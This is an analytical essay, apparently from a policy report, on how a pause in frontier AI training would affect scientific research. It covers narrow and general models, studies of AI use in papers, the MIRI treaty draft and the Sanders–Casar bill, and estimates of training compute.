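Google's announcement also doesn't report the most useful ablation, which would train the same network on the same cells without first training it on text. If that version performed as well, CellGemma would in effect be a narrow model that uses a general model's architecture. This seems possible, since the model had to learn much of what the new gene tokens mean from the cell data. But Gemma's earlier training may have helped with unfamiliar drugs, or reduced the amount of cell data the model needed.

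Freezing general models at their present level would do little immediate harm to this kind of work. MeteoWeb puts CellGemma's training data at 500 billion tokens and its effective size at 4.5 billion parameters. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the training on cells took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of what Evo 2's training took. Gemma 4 and CellGemma are already free to download, and CellGemma runs on a single workstation chip. Google might also be able to release a better small Gemma during a pause, because a small model can improve a great deal and still be less capable than today's largest ones.

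### Agents that operate narrow tools

Biomni, an agent from Stanford University and its partners, uses existing software for much of its specialised work. Kexin Huang, Jure Leskovec and colleagues described it in *Autonomous biomedical research with an artificial intelligence agent*, published in *Science* in 2026. Its first version, from 2025, had access to 150 specialised tools and 59 databases. A biologist asks a question in ordinary language, and a general model chooses the tools, writes code to run them, reads the output and revises its plan. If the biologist asked which of a patient's mutations might be harmful, the agent could run a narrow model to score each mutation, look up the worst ones in a medical database and write a summary.

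Anthropic's Claude Science also uses a general model to operate specialised tools. In Google's Agentic-Tx, a system for drug development, Gemini 2.0 Pro can use 18 tools, according to Google's *Introducing TxGemma*.

Without the general model, scientists could still use every tool and get the same predictions, but they would have to find the right programs, convert files between formats and interpret the results themselves, or ask a specialist in biological data to do it. The general model therefore mostly saves labour. The saving may be small in a well-staffed institute and large in a laboratory where nobody can program.

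If general models were frozen, agents could still improve as their tools did, but their judgement would improve much less. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this judgement. Its benchmark, SEE, has 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. Each requires a conclusion from laboratory evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image. The researchers let 11 general models search the web, and 10 could also run code.

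All 11 models scored higher with the tools. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Flash improved most, from 36.6 to 45.5 percent, but was still well behind Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which scored 54.9 percent without tools and 56.1 percent with web search. The tools corrected 708 wrong answers but made 250 right answers wrong. Nearly half of the new errors came from combining evidence badly, and another quarter from taking the wrong action. Better tools would not fix most of these errors. Biomni's specialised tools might help more than a search engine, but someone still has to decide which to use and what the output means.

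### General models that write narrow ones

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, a 2025 paper by Google researchers, describes a system that writes scientific software. As in AlphaEvolve, Gemini writes and revises programs, and an automatic checker scores them. The system most often revises promising versions but sometimes tries neglected ones. Users can also give Gemini ideas from published papers to incorporate or combine.

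One task was to merge single-cell data from different laboratories without mistaking differences in equipment for differences in biology. The system produced 40 methods that beat the best human-written ones on a public leaderboard. The top method combined two previously published techniques. On another task, the system wrote 14 models that forecast US Covid hospital admissions more accurately than the combined forecast of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

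These results are still test scores, and a search through many programs will find some that score well partly by luck. The Covid comparison also used a season that was already over. Forecasts made before the outcomes are known would be better evidence.

This way of combining models would lose the least if general models became permanently unavailable. A finished program runs without Gemini, so the 40 methods would remain usable. New programs would take longer because people would have to write them.

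Existing general models could keep writing software during a pause. Extra attempts can partly make up for the lack of a better model when a program can score the results, as they did for FunSearch. A pause would forgo the programs that today's models cannot write in any practical number of attempts.

### Specialists against generalists

Comparisons of specialised and general models seem to point in opposite directions.

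| Test | More specialised | Less specialised or larger | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein benchmark | MSAPairformer, 111 million parameters | Earlier leading models | MSAPairformer |
| Genomics | GPN-Star, 200 million parameters | A model with 40 billion parameters | GPN-Star |
| 66 drug-development tasks | Models built for single tasks | TxGemma, 27 billion parameters | TxGemma on 26, about equal on 24, specialists on 16 |
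| Experimental reasoning (SEE) | Four science-specialised models, average 25.0% | 24 general models, average 37.3% | General models |

MSAPairformer and GPN-Star can be small because both use alignments of related sequences, which show directly what evolution has preserved. A model that receives one sequence at a time has to store such patterns in its parameters. But the larger models they were compared with were also trained on biological data, so these results are better evidence about the effects of size and design than about how narrow models compare with general ones.

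The cell model GREmLN, with about 10 million parameters, also narrowly beat larger specialised models. Drug Discovery and Development reports that it scored 0.929 out of 1 on a test of identifying human immune cells, compared with 0.924 for scGPT, which has 33 million parameters. Andrea Califano, who led the work on GREmLN, argues that genes have no natural order, so a model should represent them as a network. CellGemma's developers instead ordered genes by activity, which is a reasonable way to record how active each gene is but doesn't show which genes control which others.

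TxGemma is a fairer comparison. Google made it by fine-tuning Gemma 2 on 7 million examples from drug development, then compared it with models built for single tasks, such as predicting whether a molecule is toxic. TxGemma did about as well or better on 50 of the 66 tasks. Google also made conversational versions by adding general instructions to the training data, and these were slightly worse at the predictions.

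The SEE result has several possible explanations. All four science-specialised models, the best of which scored 29.0 percent, come from the Intern-S family, and Han and colleagues warn that they also differ from the other models in size and training. Most of the researchers work for Alibaba, which makes some of the general models in the test. The Intern-S models are language models, unlike narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which could not attempt these questions. The result suggests that extra scientific training does not make up for a weaker general model, but it doesn't show that narrow systems are worse at the tasks they were built for.

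The overall pattern still makes sense. When a task has a fixed form and millions of examples, developers can design a model around the structure of the data and use all of its parameters for that task. A SEE question might combine a graph, a gel image and a paragraph of background from two sciences. There is no large collection of similar questions for training a specialist model, but a general model can draw on skills it learned elsewhere. Scientists need both kinds of model because a research project usually involves many precise predictions and a few decisions about what to do with them.

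### What narrow and general work exchange

Developers of narrow scientific models have borrowed heavily from general AI. In 2017, researchers developed the *transformer*, the network design behind modern language models, for translation. AlphaFold 2 used the transformer's central mechanism three years later. Diffusion became popular for generating pictures before biologists used it to design proteins. Biologists also use general AI's chips and software. R&D World's *CZI and NVIDIA expand virtual cell model collaboration* describes how the chip company Nvidia is providing tools to process huge biological datasets for the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropic organisation that builds cell models. Nvidia's Rory Kelleher says Nvidia is a computing company, not a healthcare one. Customers in other fields largely pay for the technology that biologists are using.

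People who expect a pause to slow narrow science can argue that it would weaken this support. If companies stopped training larger general models, they might buy fewer chips, and chip makers might invest less in the next generation. Fewer engineers would learn to run large training projects, a skill they can use at biology companies. Google DeepMind, which built both Gemma and CellGemma, might have less money for science if its general models earned less.

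The opposite argument is that general AI currently takes chips and talented people away from science, and that a pause would free them. California's law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and one run of that size would use about 7,000 times as much compute as CellGemma's training on cells.

But biologists could not use most of that computing, because they don't have enough data. Patricia Brennan of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative told R&D World that producing large biological datasets and making them consistent has been a bottleneck. Engineers who left general AI could help make the datasets consistent, so they would probably help biology more than the chips would. A pause would not by itself move the engineers or the chips into biology. Companies would have good commercial reasons to use the spare chips to serve more customers with existing models, unless governments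 or charities paid for scientific work instead.

A pause of a year or two also seems likely to slow narrow science less than feared. Published methods would remain available, and researchers could keep inventing new ones on small models, as they did with the transformer. AlphaFold 2 came three years after the transformer, which suggests that if a short pause did lead to fewer new methods, much of the effect on narrow science would come only after the pause had ended. A long pause would be more damaging, especially if investment in chips fell and experienced engineers left the field.

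## How much of all research uses each kind of AI

Researchers and journalists mostly write about successes, so famous advances are a biased sample of how research uses AI. Counting papers across the whole literature shows how far AI has spread, but the result depends heavily on which uses are counted. About one in 15 natural science papers is openly about AI or uses it as a method, but by late 2025 most biomedical papers showed signs that a language model had helped to write them.

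### Papers that mention AI

Stanford HAI counted about 80,150 AI-related papers in the natural sciences in 2025, up 26 percent from 63,547 in 2024.

| Field | AI-related papers, 2025 | Share of all papers in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Earth science | 20,460 | 8.8% |
| Life sciences | 28,910 | 6.5% |
| Physical sciences | 33,050 | 5.8% |
| All natural sciences | 80,150 | 6.8% |

Some papers belong to more than one field, so the three fields add up to more than the total. In 2010, every share was below 1 percent.

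These figures don't separate narrow systems from general ones. *This Time Is Different* (2026) comes a little closer by counting generative AI papers separately. Its search of titles and abstracts in all academic fields, including computer science, found about 828,000 papers from 2024 that mentioned AI. A little over 40,000 of them, or 5 percent, used terms from generative AI. Of the 113,450 generative AI papers published up to 2024, 16,674 named a ready-made tool such as ChatGPT, and 84,367 named an underlying technique such as the transformer.

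Even this split is only a rough guide. A hospital team that trains a transformer to read one type of scan has built a narrow system, but its paper would count as generative AI. A paper about students cheating with ChatGPT would count as using a tool. Still, only 20 percent of the papers that named ready-made tools had an author from a computer science department, compared with 38 percent of those that named a technique, which suggests why general models spread so easily.

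### Signs of undeclared use

A search of titles and abstracts misses researchers who use AI without mentioning it there. For example, the Florida chemists who tested predicted crystals with Claude's help would count only if their paper's title or abstract mentioned AI.

Help with writing is easier to detect, because language models favour certain words. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, studied 1.19 million open-access papers using 379 such words. They projected each word's use from its trend in 2018–2022, before ChatGPT could have had much influence. The word "these", for instance, should have appeared in 33 percent of abstracts in December 2025, but it appeared in 50 percent. Even if language models put "these" in every abstract they touched, they must have touched at least

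(0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) = 0.25

or 25 percent of abstracts. Searching for many marker words at once gives a higher and more accurate figure. For full papers, the estimate rose from 19 percent in 2023 to 52 percent in 2024 and 77 percent in 2025, and reached 89 percent in December 2025.

The method worked well on simulated data, but it assumes that people's own vocabulary would have continued its earlier trend. If scientists have picked up words from reading AI-written text, the estimate is too high, and if they have learned to avoid those words, it is too low. A paper also counts as using AI if a model polished just one paragraph. Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI in 68 percent of random 255-word passages from discussion sections, but in only 32 percent of those from methods sections. Use also varied by country in 2025, from 28 percent of papers in the UK to 85 percent in South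 Korea.

Earlier estimates were much lower. Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) put the figure at up to 22 percent for computer science papers and up to 9 percent for mathematics papers by September 2024. Their method compares papers with text produced by a language model, so the results depend on which model produced the text and what instructions it was given. Two studies of this type estimated 18 and 35 percent for the same set of computer science abstracts. The higher biomedical estimate fits better with what researchers report. In a mid-2025 survey by the publisher Wiley, cited by Holzwarth and colleagues, over 70 percent of respondents said they used language models for help with writing. Some users may not have admitted using them, but people interested in AI may have been more likely to respond.

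None of these methods can detect whether a researcher used a model to write code or summarise papers, so the share of research that uses general models in some way is probably higher than the share with signs of AI use in the text.

### A study of 41 million papers

The largest study of how AI affects research is *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026). It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and looked at those that openly use AI. The researchers left out computer science and mathematics because they wanted to study the use of AI, not its development.

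The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to recognise AI papers from their titles and abstracts. Its first examples came from eight well-known AI journals and conferences, and later ones from a wider set of publications. Experts then labelled 1,320 papers, with three judging each one. The model scored 0.875 out of 1 on a measure combining the share of its choices that were right with the share of AI papers it found. It identified 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75 percent of the total. This is far below Stanford HAI's share for 2025, partly because the study goes back to 1980.

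Hao and colleagues divided the papers into three periods.

| Period | Years | Common methods |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 1980–2014 | Support vector machines, principal component analysis |
| Deep learning | 2015–2022 | Convolutional neural networks |
| Generative AI | 2023 onward | Older methods, and increasingly language models |

The periods group papers by date, not method, so a 2024 paper that uses a convolutional network to read mammograms falls in the generative period even though the network is a narrow system.

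Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received nearly five times as many citations, and became team leaders 1.37 years sooner. But the study counted anyone who had ever published an AI paper as a user, which makes prolific authors more likely to be counted. If 1 paper in 100 used AI at random, someone who wrote 60 papers would have a 45 percent chance of being counted as a user, while someone who wrote five would have a 5 percent chance.

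A fairer comparison gave much smaller gains. The researchers compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar early records but never used it. By the tenth year, the users were publishing 9.6 percent more papers a year and receiving 24 percent more citations. Even these figures may be too high, because the comparison group leaves out everyone who published an AI paper later, and productive scientists had more chances to do so.

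### Did AI narrow science?

Hao and colleagues also found that AI papers cover a narrower range of topics. They used a language model to place each paper in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They repeatedly drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, and measured the distance from the centre of each group to its farthest paper. The typical distance was 4.63 percent shorter for AI papers. Papers that cited the same AI paper were 22 percent less likely to cite one another than papers that cited the same non-AI paper, which suggests that AI papers lead to less discussion among scientists.

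According to the study, the most likely reason is that AI needs data. Scientists used AI most on topics whose papers often mention data, and this link grew stronger in each period. As a result, questions with little data, such as how some natural phenomena began, may get less attention.

The result doesn't show that science as a whole has narrowed, though the concern is reasonable. AI papers share a technical vocabulary, which could place them closer together even if their subjects were just as varied. Adding AI papers to the literature also can't reduce its total range unless they replace work on other topics.

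The study also provides little information about the use of ChatGPT and similar models. Hao and colleagues repeated the analyses they could on 4.8 million papers from the generative period and found similar patterns, but the period was too short to follow anyone's career. More seriously, BERT classified papers using only their titles and abstracts, so it could miss AI use that these didn't mention. If the estimates for biomedicine are right, language models helped to write most of the recent biomedical papers that the study classed as non-AI.

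In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) used the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025 to measure changes in how much vocabulary randomly chosen pairs of papers shared. The overlap hardly changed in physics and mathematics. Computer science papers had been growing more alike since well before ChatGPT, and this trend slowed slightly after 2021. Biomedical papers seemed to become more alike after 2022, but most of the change came from standard passages about licences, data and authors' roles.

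This is good evidence against a sudden narrowing, but the paper's title overstates the result, because vocabulary can show whether scientists write about different things but not whether they discover more.

### Do language models make scientists more productive?

In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined 2.1 million preprints (papers posted before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite old abstracts, then flagged newer abstracts that resembled the rewritten ones. They treated an author's first flagged abstract as the point when that author started using a language model, and compared the author's later output with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

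Adopters' output rose by 36 percent on arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computer science. It rose by 53 percent on bioRxiv, which covers biology, and by 60 percent on SSRN, which covers social science and law. The gains were largest for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, as one would expect if the models mainly helped people write in a second language.

Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that dating adoption this way can produce an apparent rise in output when output hasn't changed. Suppose an author posts an average of one paper a month, and each paper has a 20 percent chance of being flagged at random. The month before the first flag contains only unflagged papers, so it averages 0.8 papers. Later months average 1, so output seems to have risen by 25 percent. When Renault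 and colleagues replaced the AI detector with a search for the words "data", "paper" or "find", they got almost the same rise.

In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues accepted that the problem is real but argued that it explains only part of the rise. They tried several methods that avoid it. When they added authors who adopted language models later to the comparison group, the gain fell to about 7 percent. They also took authors with flagged papers in 2023 and found that their output rose by 17 to 25 percent between the first half of 2022 and the first half of 2024, depending on how strict the detector was. This second method had no comparison group, so it could not show how much output would have risen anyway. The researchers found no gain when they applied either method to years before ChatGPT.

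The reply makes a convincing case that some link remains, but it is much weaker than the original figures suggested. The link may not be causal, since scientists may turn to a language model when they already have more results to write up. Faster writing, without faster research, could also produce a gain of this size. If writing takes a fifth of the work on a paper and a model halves the writing work, each paper takes 10 percent less work, and a scientist can produce 11 percent more papers in the same time.

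### Quality

Kusumegi and colleagues also found that polished writing has become a worse guide to quality. Preprints with more complex prose were more likely to appear in a journal or conference by June 2024 if they showed no signs of AI use, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 papers submitted to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal. This doesn't prove that language models make research worse, because authors with weak results may rely on them more. But editors have lost a quick way to sort submissions just as they are receiving more of them.

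The evidence on what researchers read is more encouraging. After adopting language models, they cited books 12 percent more often, and the other work they cited was slightly newer and no more famous. One would expect the opposite if the models led everyone to the same well-known papers.

### Papers, discoveries and benefits

The studies of the whole literature measure papers, citations and wording, so they can't show how many discoveries or benefits AI has added. AI could lead to more papers without more discoveries, or to more discoveries without more benefits. For example, FutureHouse's work on Robin led to a paper proposing the glaucoma drug ripasudil for a common cause of blindness. That proposal would become a medical discovery if trials showed that the drug works for that disease, and a benefit once patients kept their sight because of it.

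A saving of time too small to notice in any single laboratory could still be worth more than a celebrated discovery. Suppose language models save five million researchers two hours a week for 45 weeks a year. That is 450 million hours, or 250,000 years of full-time work. A breakthrough that saved 10,000 researchers a year of work each would save 10,000 years. Even if researchers wasted nine-tenths of the time they gained from language models, the remaining 25,000 years would be worth more than twice as much as the breakthrough, and they would gain that time again every year.

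Researchers could also waste the saved time on writing more papers. Suppose one of these researchers spends the 90 hours she saves in a year on an extra paper that contains nothing new. Three reviewers spend five hours each on it, and 100 other scientists each spend half an hour finding that it is no use to them. The paper has then used up all the time she saved and another 65 hours of her colleagues' time. Universities and funders encourage this when they reward people for the number of papers they publish. Even well-spent time may add little in fields where slow experiments or other bottlenecks limit progress.

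The available studies don't show which outcome is more common. Researchers could test this with a randomised trial, giving some research groups better models and counting, several years later, how many of each group's results other scientists had confirmed or used. During a pause in frontier training, researchers would keep the writing help these studies measured, because it came from models already in use by the end of 2025.

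## Which past advances a training pause would have blocked

Whether a pause would have stopped a particular advance depends on what the pause restricted and when it took effect. Proposals range from a treaty that would limit even training runs smaller than Evo 2's to a ban on a few kinds of AI research.

### Four designs

The strictest of the four designs comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft a treaty led by the United States and China that might last for decades. It sets these limits on training compute:

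- *Up to 10²² FLOP:* developers need no approval.
- *From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:* developers hand over their code and data, inspectors from both countries approve the run in writing, and the training may use only techniques on an official list.
- *Above 10²⁴ FLOP:* the treaty bans the run.
- *Further training of models that predate the treaty:* the treaty bans anything above 10²³ FLOP.

The draft also restricts research into better ways of training general models and into more efficient AI chips. It explicitly permits research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, and a technical body could let medical projects exceed 10²⁴ FLOP.

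A much narrower pause would stop only work on AI that improves AI, such as automated AI research and chip design. Companies could still train large models for biology or mathematics. The argument for this design is that a model's abilities depend heavily on its training data, so a biology model is unlikely to become good at AI research by accident. Companies would also keep a profitable business, which gives them less reason to cheat. But regulators would have to examine what goes into every large training run, and a company could claim that practice at AI research also makes its model better at biology.

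Anthony Aguirre's Keep The Future Human proposes barring systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold would clearly be allowed, because it is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Developers could also combine several limited programs into a general, capable system, as long as people could monitor and control it. Co-Scientist would probably be allowed, because scientists choose which of its ideas to test. The 10,000 agents that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem are a harder case, because they were general and highly capable, and they worked for days with little human direction.

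The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would ban superintelligence permanently and pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Some violations could carry up to 20 years in prison, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

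The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have published two definitions of superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary, includes systems that "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of domains or tasks. The press release for the bill's introduction, which Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers to systems that exceed human abilities across most domains. A model that only equalled people at many kinds of work could therefore meet the summary's definition but not the press release's. Both definitions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity.

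The temporary pause has a separate trigger and would apply to systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Developers of qualifying models would need government authorisation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke of possible medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for science or medicine, although a limit of 10²⁵ would leave most scientific models alone. Roll Call also describes a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to help design biological weapons or to deceive people. Depending on how regulators interpreted it, this ban could cover a small biology model or a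 general model already in use.

The bill is still in committee. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new one, where Democrats will control both chambers.

### How much compute the advances took

Published details are enough for rough estimates of what most of the leading systems took to train. For AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, one can multiply the number of chips by their top speed and the training time, then by 0.4, because chips in training typically run at around 40 percent of their top speed. GraphCast's 32 chips could each do about 2.75 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and four weeks is about 2.4 × 10⁶ seconds:

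32 × (2.75 × 10¹⁴) × (2.4 × 10⁶) × 0.4 ≈ 8 × 10²¹ FLOP

The figures for GNoME and Vara's mammography software are loose upper limits, based on the amount of training data and generous guesses about model size.

| System | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis | Under MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 3 × 10²¹ | 64 chips for about 11 days | No approval needed |
| GraphCast | 8 × 10²¹ | 32 chips for about four weeks | No approval needed, but close |
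| GNoME | Under 10²¹ | Rough upper limit | No approval needed |
| Vara's mammography software | Under 10²¹ | Rough upper limit | No approval needed |
| Gemma 4 E4B, CellGemma's base | About 3 × 10²³ | 6 × N × D, assuming 11 trillion tokens, as for its predecessor | Monitored |
| ESM3, largest version | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | Developers' figure | Banned without an exemption |
| Evo 2, largest version | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 6 × N × D | Banned without an exemption |
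| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | Epoch AI's estimate | Banned |

The narrow systems' training compute is far below the limits that matter most. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, could perform 10²² FLOP in roughly a week. At that rate, the same chips could train AlphaFold 2 in about two days. GPT-4 is the only system in the table above the 10²⁵ FLOP limit reported for the Sanders–Casar bill.

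MIRI's training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would affect far more than the few most advanced models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues.

### Awkward cases

*Large biology models.* ESM3 and Evo 2 are scientific foundation models, but their largest versions each took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Losing those versions might not have mattered much. EvolutionaryScale designed its fluorescent protein with a 7-billion-parameter version of ESM3, while the largest has 98 billion parameters. Training the smaller version on as much data as the largest would have taken about 8 × 10²² FLOP, which the treaty would allow under supervision. Evo 2 also has a 7-billion-parameter version, which took about 10²³ FLOP.

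The list of approved techniques could have been a bigger obstacle for Evo 2. Researchers first developed its family of networks partly to model language with less computation than a transformer needs. A method that lets biologists process long stretches of DNA efficiently might also reduce the computation needed to train general models, which is what the treaty's research restrictions are meant to prevent.

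*Adapted general models.* MIRI's draft would have allowed CellGemma, with monitoring of both the base model's training and the later training on cells. The base model would have reached the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit only if Google had trained it on more than about 37 trillion tokens, and the training on cells took about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. The largest versions of the older Cell2Sentence-Scale and TxGemma started from Gemma 2 27B, which Google trained on 13 trillion tokens, using about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A treaty in force before 2024 would have blocked that base model, and with it the cancer drug prediction that Google and Yale tested.

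Developers could still adapt a base model that already existed, within limits. CellGemma's training on cells used 500 billion tokens, and repeating it on a model with more than about 33 billion parameters would exceed the 10²³ FLOP cap.

Some narrow models depend on general ones. Google's system for writing scientific software produced 14 Covid forecasting models. Each would probably fall under any compute limit by itself, but Gemini wrote them. Small general models can also depend on larger ones. Google trained Gemma 3, the generation before the one CellGemma is built on, partly to imitate a larger model's outputs. Counting only the compute used in the final training run misses this dependence.

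A pause aimed only at AI that improves AI would be hard to apply to Google's AlphaEvolve. Mathematicians can use it to find arrangements of spheres, but Google also used it to shorten Gemini's training time by about 1 percent. Regulators could allow the first use and prohibit the second, but they would then have to police how people use the system as well as how Google trained it.

Research restrictions might have affected AlphaFold 2 more than any compute limit would have, because it used attention, the transformer's central mechanism. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, and they propose a treaty that would restrict future research that produces such gains. If a similar treaty had been in force in 2017, the transformer's inventors might have been unable to publish it.

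### The start date

In the simplest version of the test, the pause stops only the training of general models more capable than those already in use. This table shows what that pause would have blocked if it had lasted until now.

| Start | Best-known general model left in use | Advances kept | Advances blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 | AlphaFold 2, AI weather forecasts, GNoME, mammography software, antibiotic candidates | Almost all the work of general models in mathematics, biology and clinics |
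| Mid-2023 | GPT-4 | The above, plus much of the help with writing and probably FunSearch | AlphaEvolve, Co-Scientist and the proofs of 2026 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | All of the above | None so far |

The claim that a pause would preserve most of AI's scientific benefits looks strong for a pause starting in 2020. Most of the advances in routine use are in protein prediction, weather forecasting and mammography, and none of them needed a model beyond GPT-3. The claim would also have looked strong in 2023, before general models had produced much science.

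Most of the major AI results in mathematics came from models trained after 2023, and a training halt at the start of 2026 would probably have blocked many of them. FunSearch suggests that people could have got further with older models by making many more attempts, but nobody has shown that GPT-4 could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, however much anyone spent running it.

Clinics would have lost less from a 2023 halt. Penda Health's AI Consult ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, but Penda could have built a similar tool with GPT-4. The main difference would have been cost. GPT-4 originally cost 6 to 12 times as much as GPT-4o did during Penda's trial, so the model fee would have been about 24 to 48 cents per patient instead of 4. Antibiotic spending fell by 15 cents per patient, which would not have covered the higher fee. A pause that let companies train cheaper models of equal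 ability would have avoided this extra cost.

What a pause would have blocked depends as much on its length as on its start date. The open letter of March 2023 called for a pause of at least six months. If a six-month pause had delayed all later work on general models by the same amount, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof would have been delayed from September 2026 to around March 2027.

A fixed compute limit allows more capable models over time, because training methods improve. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so in 2020 MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ would have allowed a run three times as large. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. On that trend, 10²⁴ FLOP in 2026 achieves what 2.7 × 10²⁵ would have achieved in 2023, which is slightly more than GPT-4's training used. A treaty that began now might therefore let developers train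 new models about as capable as GPT-4, under supervision. The trend is only an average, but it suggests that science would lose less from a late start than the 10²⁴ limit alone would lead one to expect.

A late start would also make a treaty harder to enforce. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought that existing models were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, so inspectors could concentrate on training. In a release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted, the sponsors of the US bill now say that AI can automate research to build smarter AI. If so, inspectors would also need to watch how people use existing models. A laboratory running thousands of agents on a biology problem could then face checks even if it was not training any models.

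### Why exemptions are contested

An inspector can estimate the compute of a training run from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, but the purpose of the run is much harder to establish. Suppose a company wants to train a medical assistant with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Patients and doctors use ordinary language, so the company makes 90 percent of the training data general text. The finished model answers medical questions well, but it is a general model that can also write software and plan a business, even though the company may have been honest about its purpose.

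Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would see the code and data before a run began, and the technical body could examine the model during training and stop the run. Those powers would make crude cheating difficult. They would also expose trade secrets and patient records to foreign inspectors, although the draft forbids inspectors to take data away. The United States and China could each veto an exemption, so a European hospital might lose permission for a cancer model because of an unrelated political dispute.

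Exemptions based on training data would be easier to check than exemptions based on purpose. An inspector can see that Evo 2 learned from DNA and GraphCast from weather records, and neither could become a general language model by training on more of the same kind of data. A data-based exemption would have allowed both systems but not CellGemma's base model, which learned from text. It seems the most practical way to protect narrow scientific systems, but it does not address biological dangers.

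*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the use of AI to create new viruses as a sign that AI could help people make biological weapons. In 2025, for example, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used Evo models to design whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the designs worked. Such viruses might one day treat resistant infections. They cannot infect people, so the experiment does not show that anyone could design a human pathogen this way, but the ability to write a working viral genome is relevant to making both treatments and pathogens.

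Evo 2's developers trained it without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But the model is free to download, and a skilled user could try to train it on those genomes. A compute limit would be a poor safeguard against this, because small genomics models such as GPN-Star can outperform much larger ones. Controls on dangerous data and on who can order synthetic DNA would address the risk more directly.

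## How much future benefit a pause would forgo

The *forgone benefit* of a pause is the value that would have arrived without it but arrives late or never because of it. Most of that value would come from models that nobody has trained yet, so past advances are only a rough guide to its size. People who expect the loss to be small usually argue as follows:

1. Narrow systems produced most of the AI advances that have proved their worth.
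2. A frontier training pause would leave narrow systems alone.
3. Existing general models would stay in use.
4. Most of AI's benefit would therefore survive a pause.

The premises are mostly true, although the strictest proposals would also stop some large biology models. But the conclusion follows only if future benefits will come from the same kinds of systems as past benefits did, and critics of a pause deny that.

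### The case for a small loss

Max Tegmark, the physicist who recommends tool AI, opposes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually every task. Nextgov reported that he calls it "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable". He compares it to human cloning, which he says nobody thinks society must allow to get vaccines. The comparison shows that a ban on one technology can leave related ones intact. But vaccine makers never needed cloning, whereas some recent narrow models, such as Google's Covid forecasters, exist because a general model wrote them.

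Tegmark's own plan also relies on a powerful AI, probably a general one. People would specify what a tool must do, and this AI, though untrusted, would write the code and a proof that the code meets the specification. People would have to check only the proof. If that AI is a general model, the tools available during a pause would depend on how capable general models were when the pause began.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep The Future Human* gives more reasons to expect a small loss. He argues that people have barely begun to use the AI they already have, and that many of the best systems for scientific prediction are narrow and need far less compute than the limit he proposes. Medicine already has talented researchers, and he would give them better tools instead of building digital replacements. He grants that cures would take longer, but says they would be of little use if AI led to a global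 conflict. If some benefits require AGI, he says humanity can wait until AGI is safe to build, and almost everyone will still enjoy them.

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in September 2026 that a pause could speed up other sciences for a while. He would stop only work on AI that improves AI. Companies now put much of their money, data and computing into that work, and he expects them to turn to fields such as biology and materials if they have to give it up. He thinks that without a pause, companies racing to improve their own AI would outbid scientists for chips. He guesses that spending a frontier model's entire budget on biology alone would produce a model 10 to 100 times more capable in that field.

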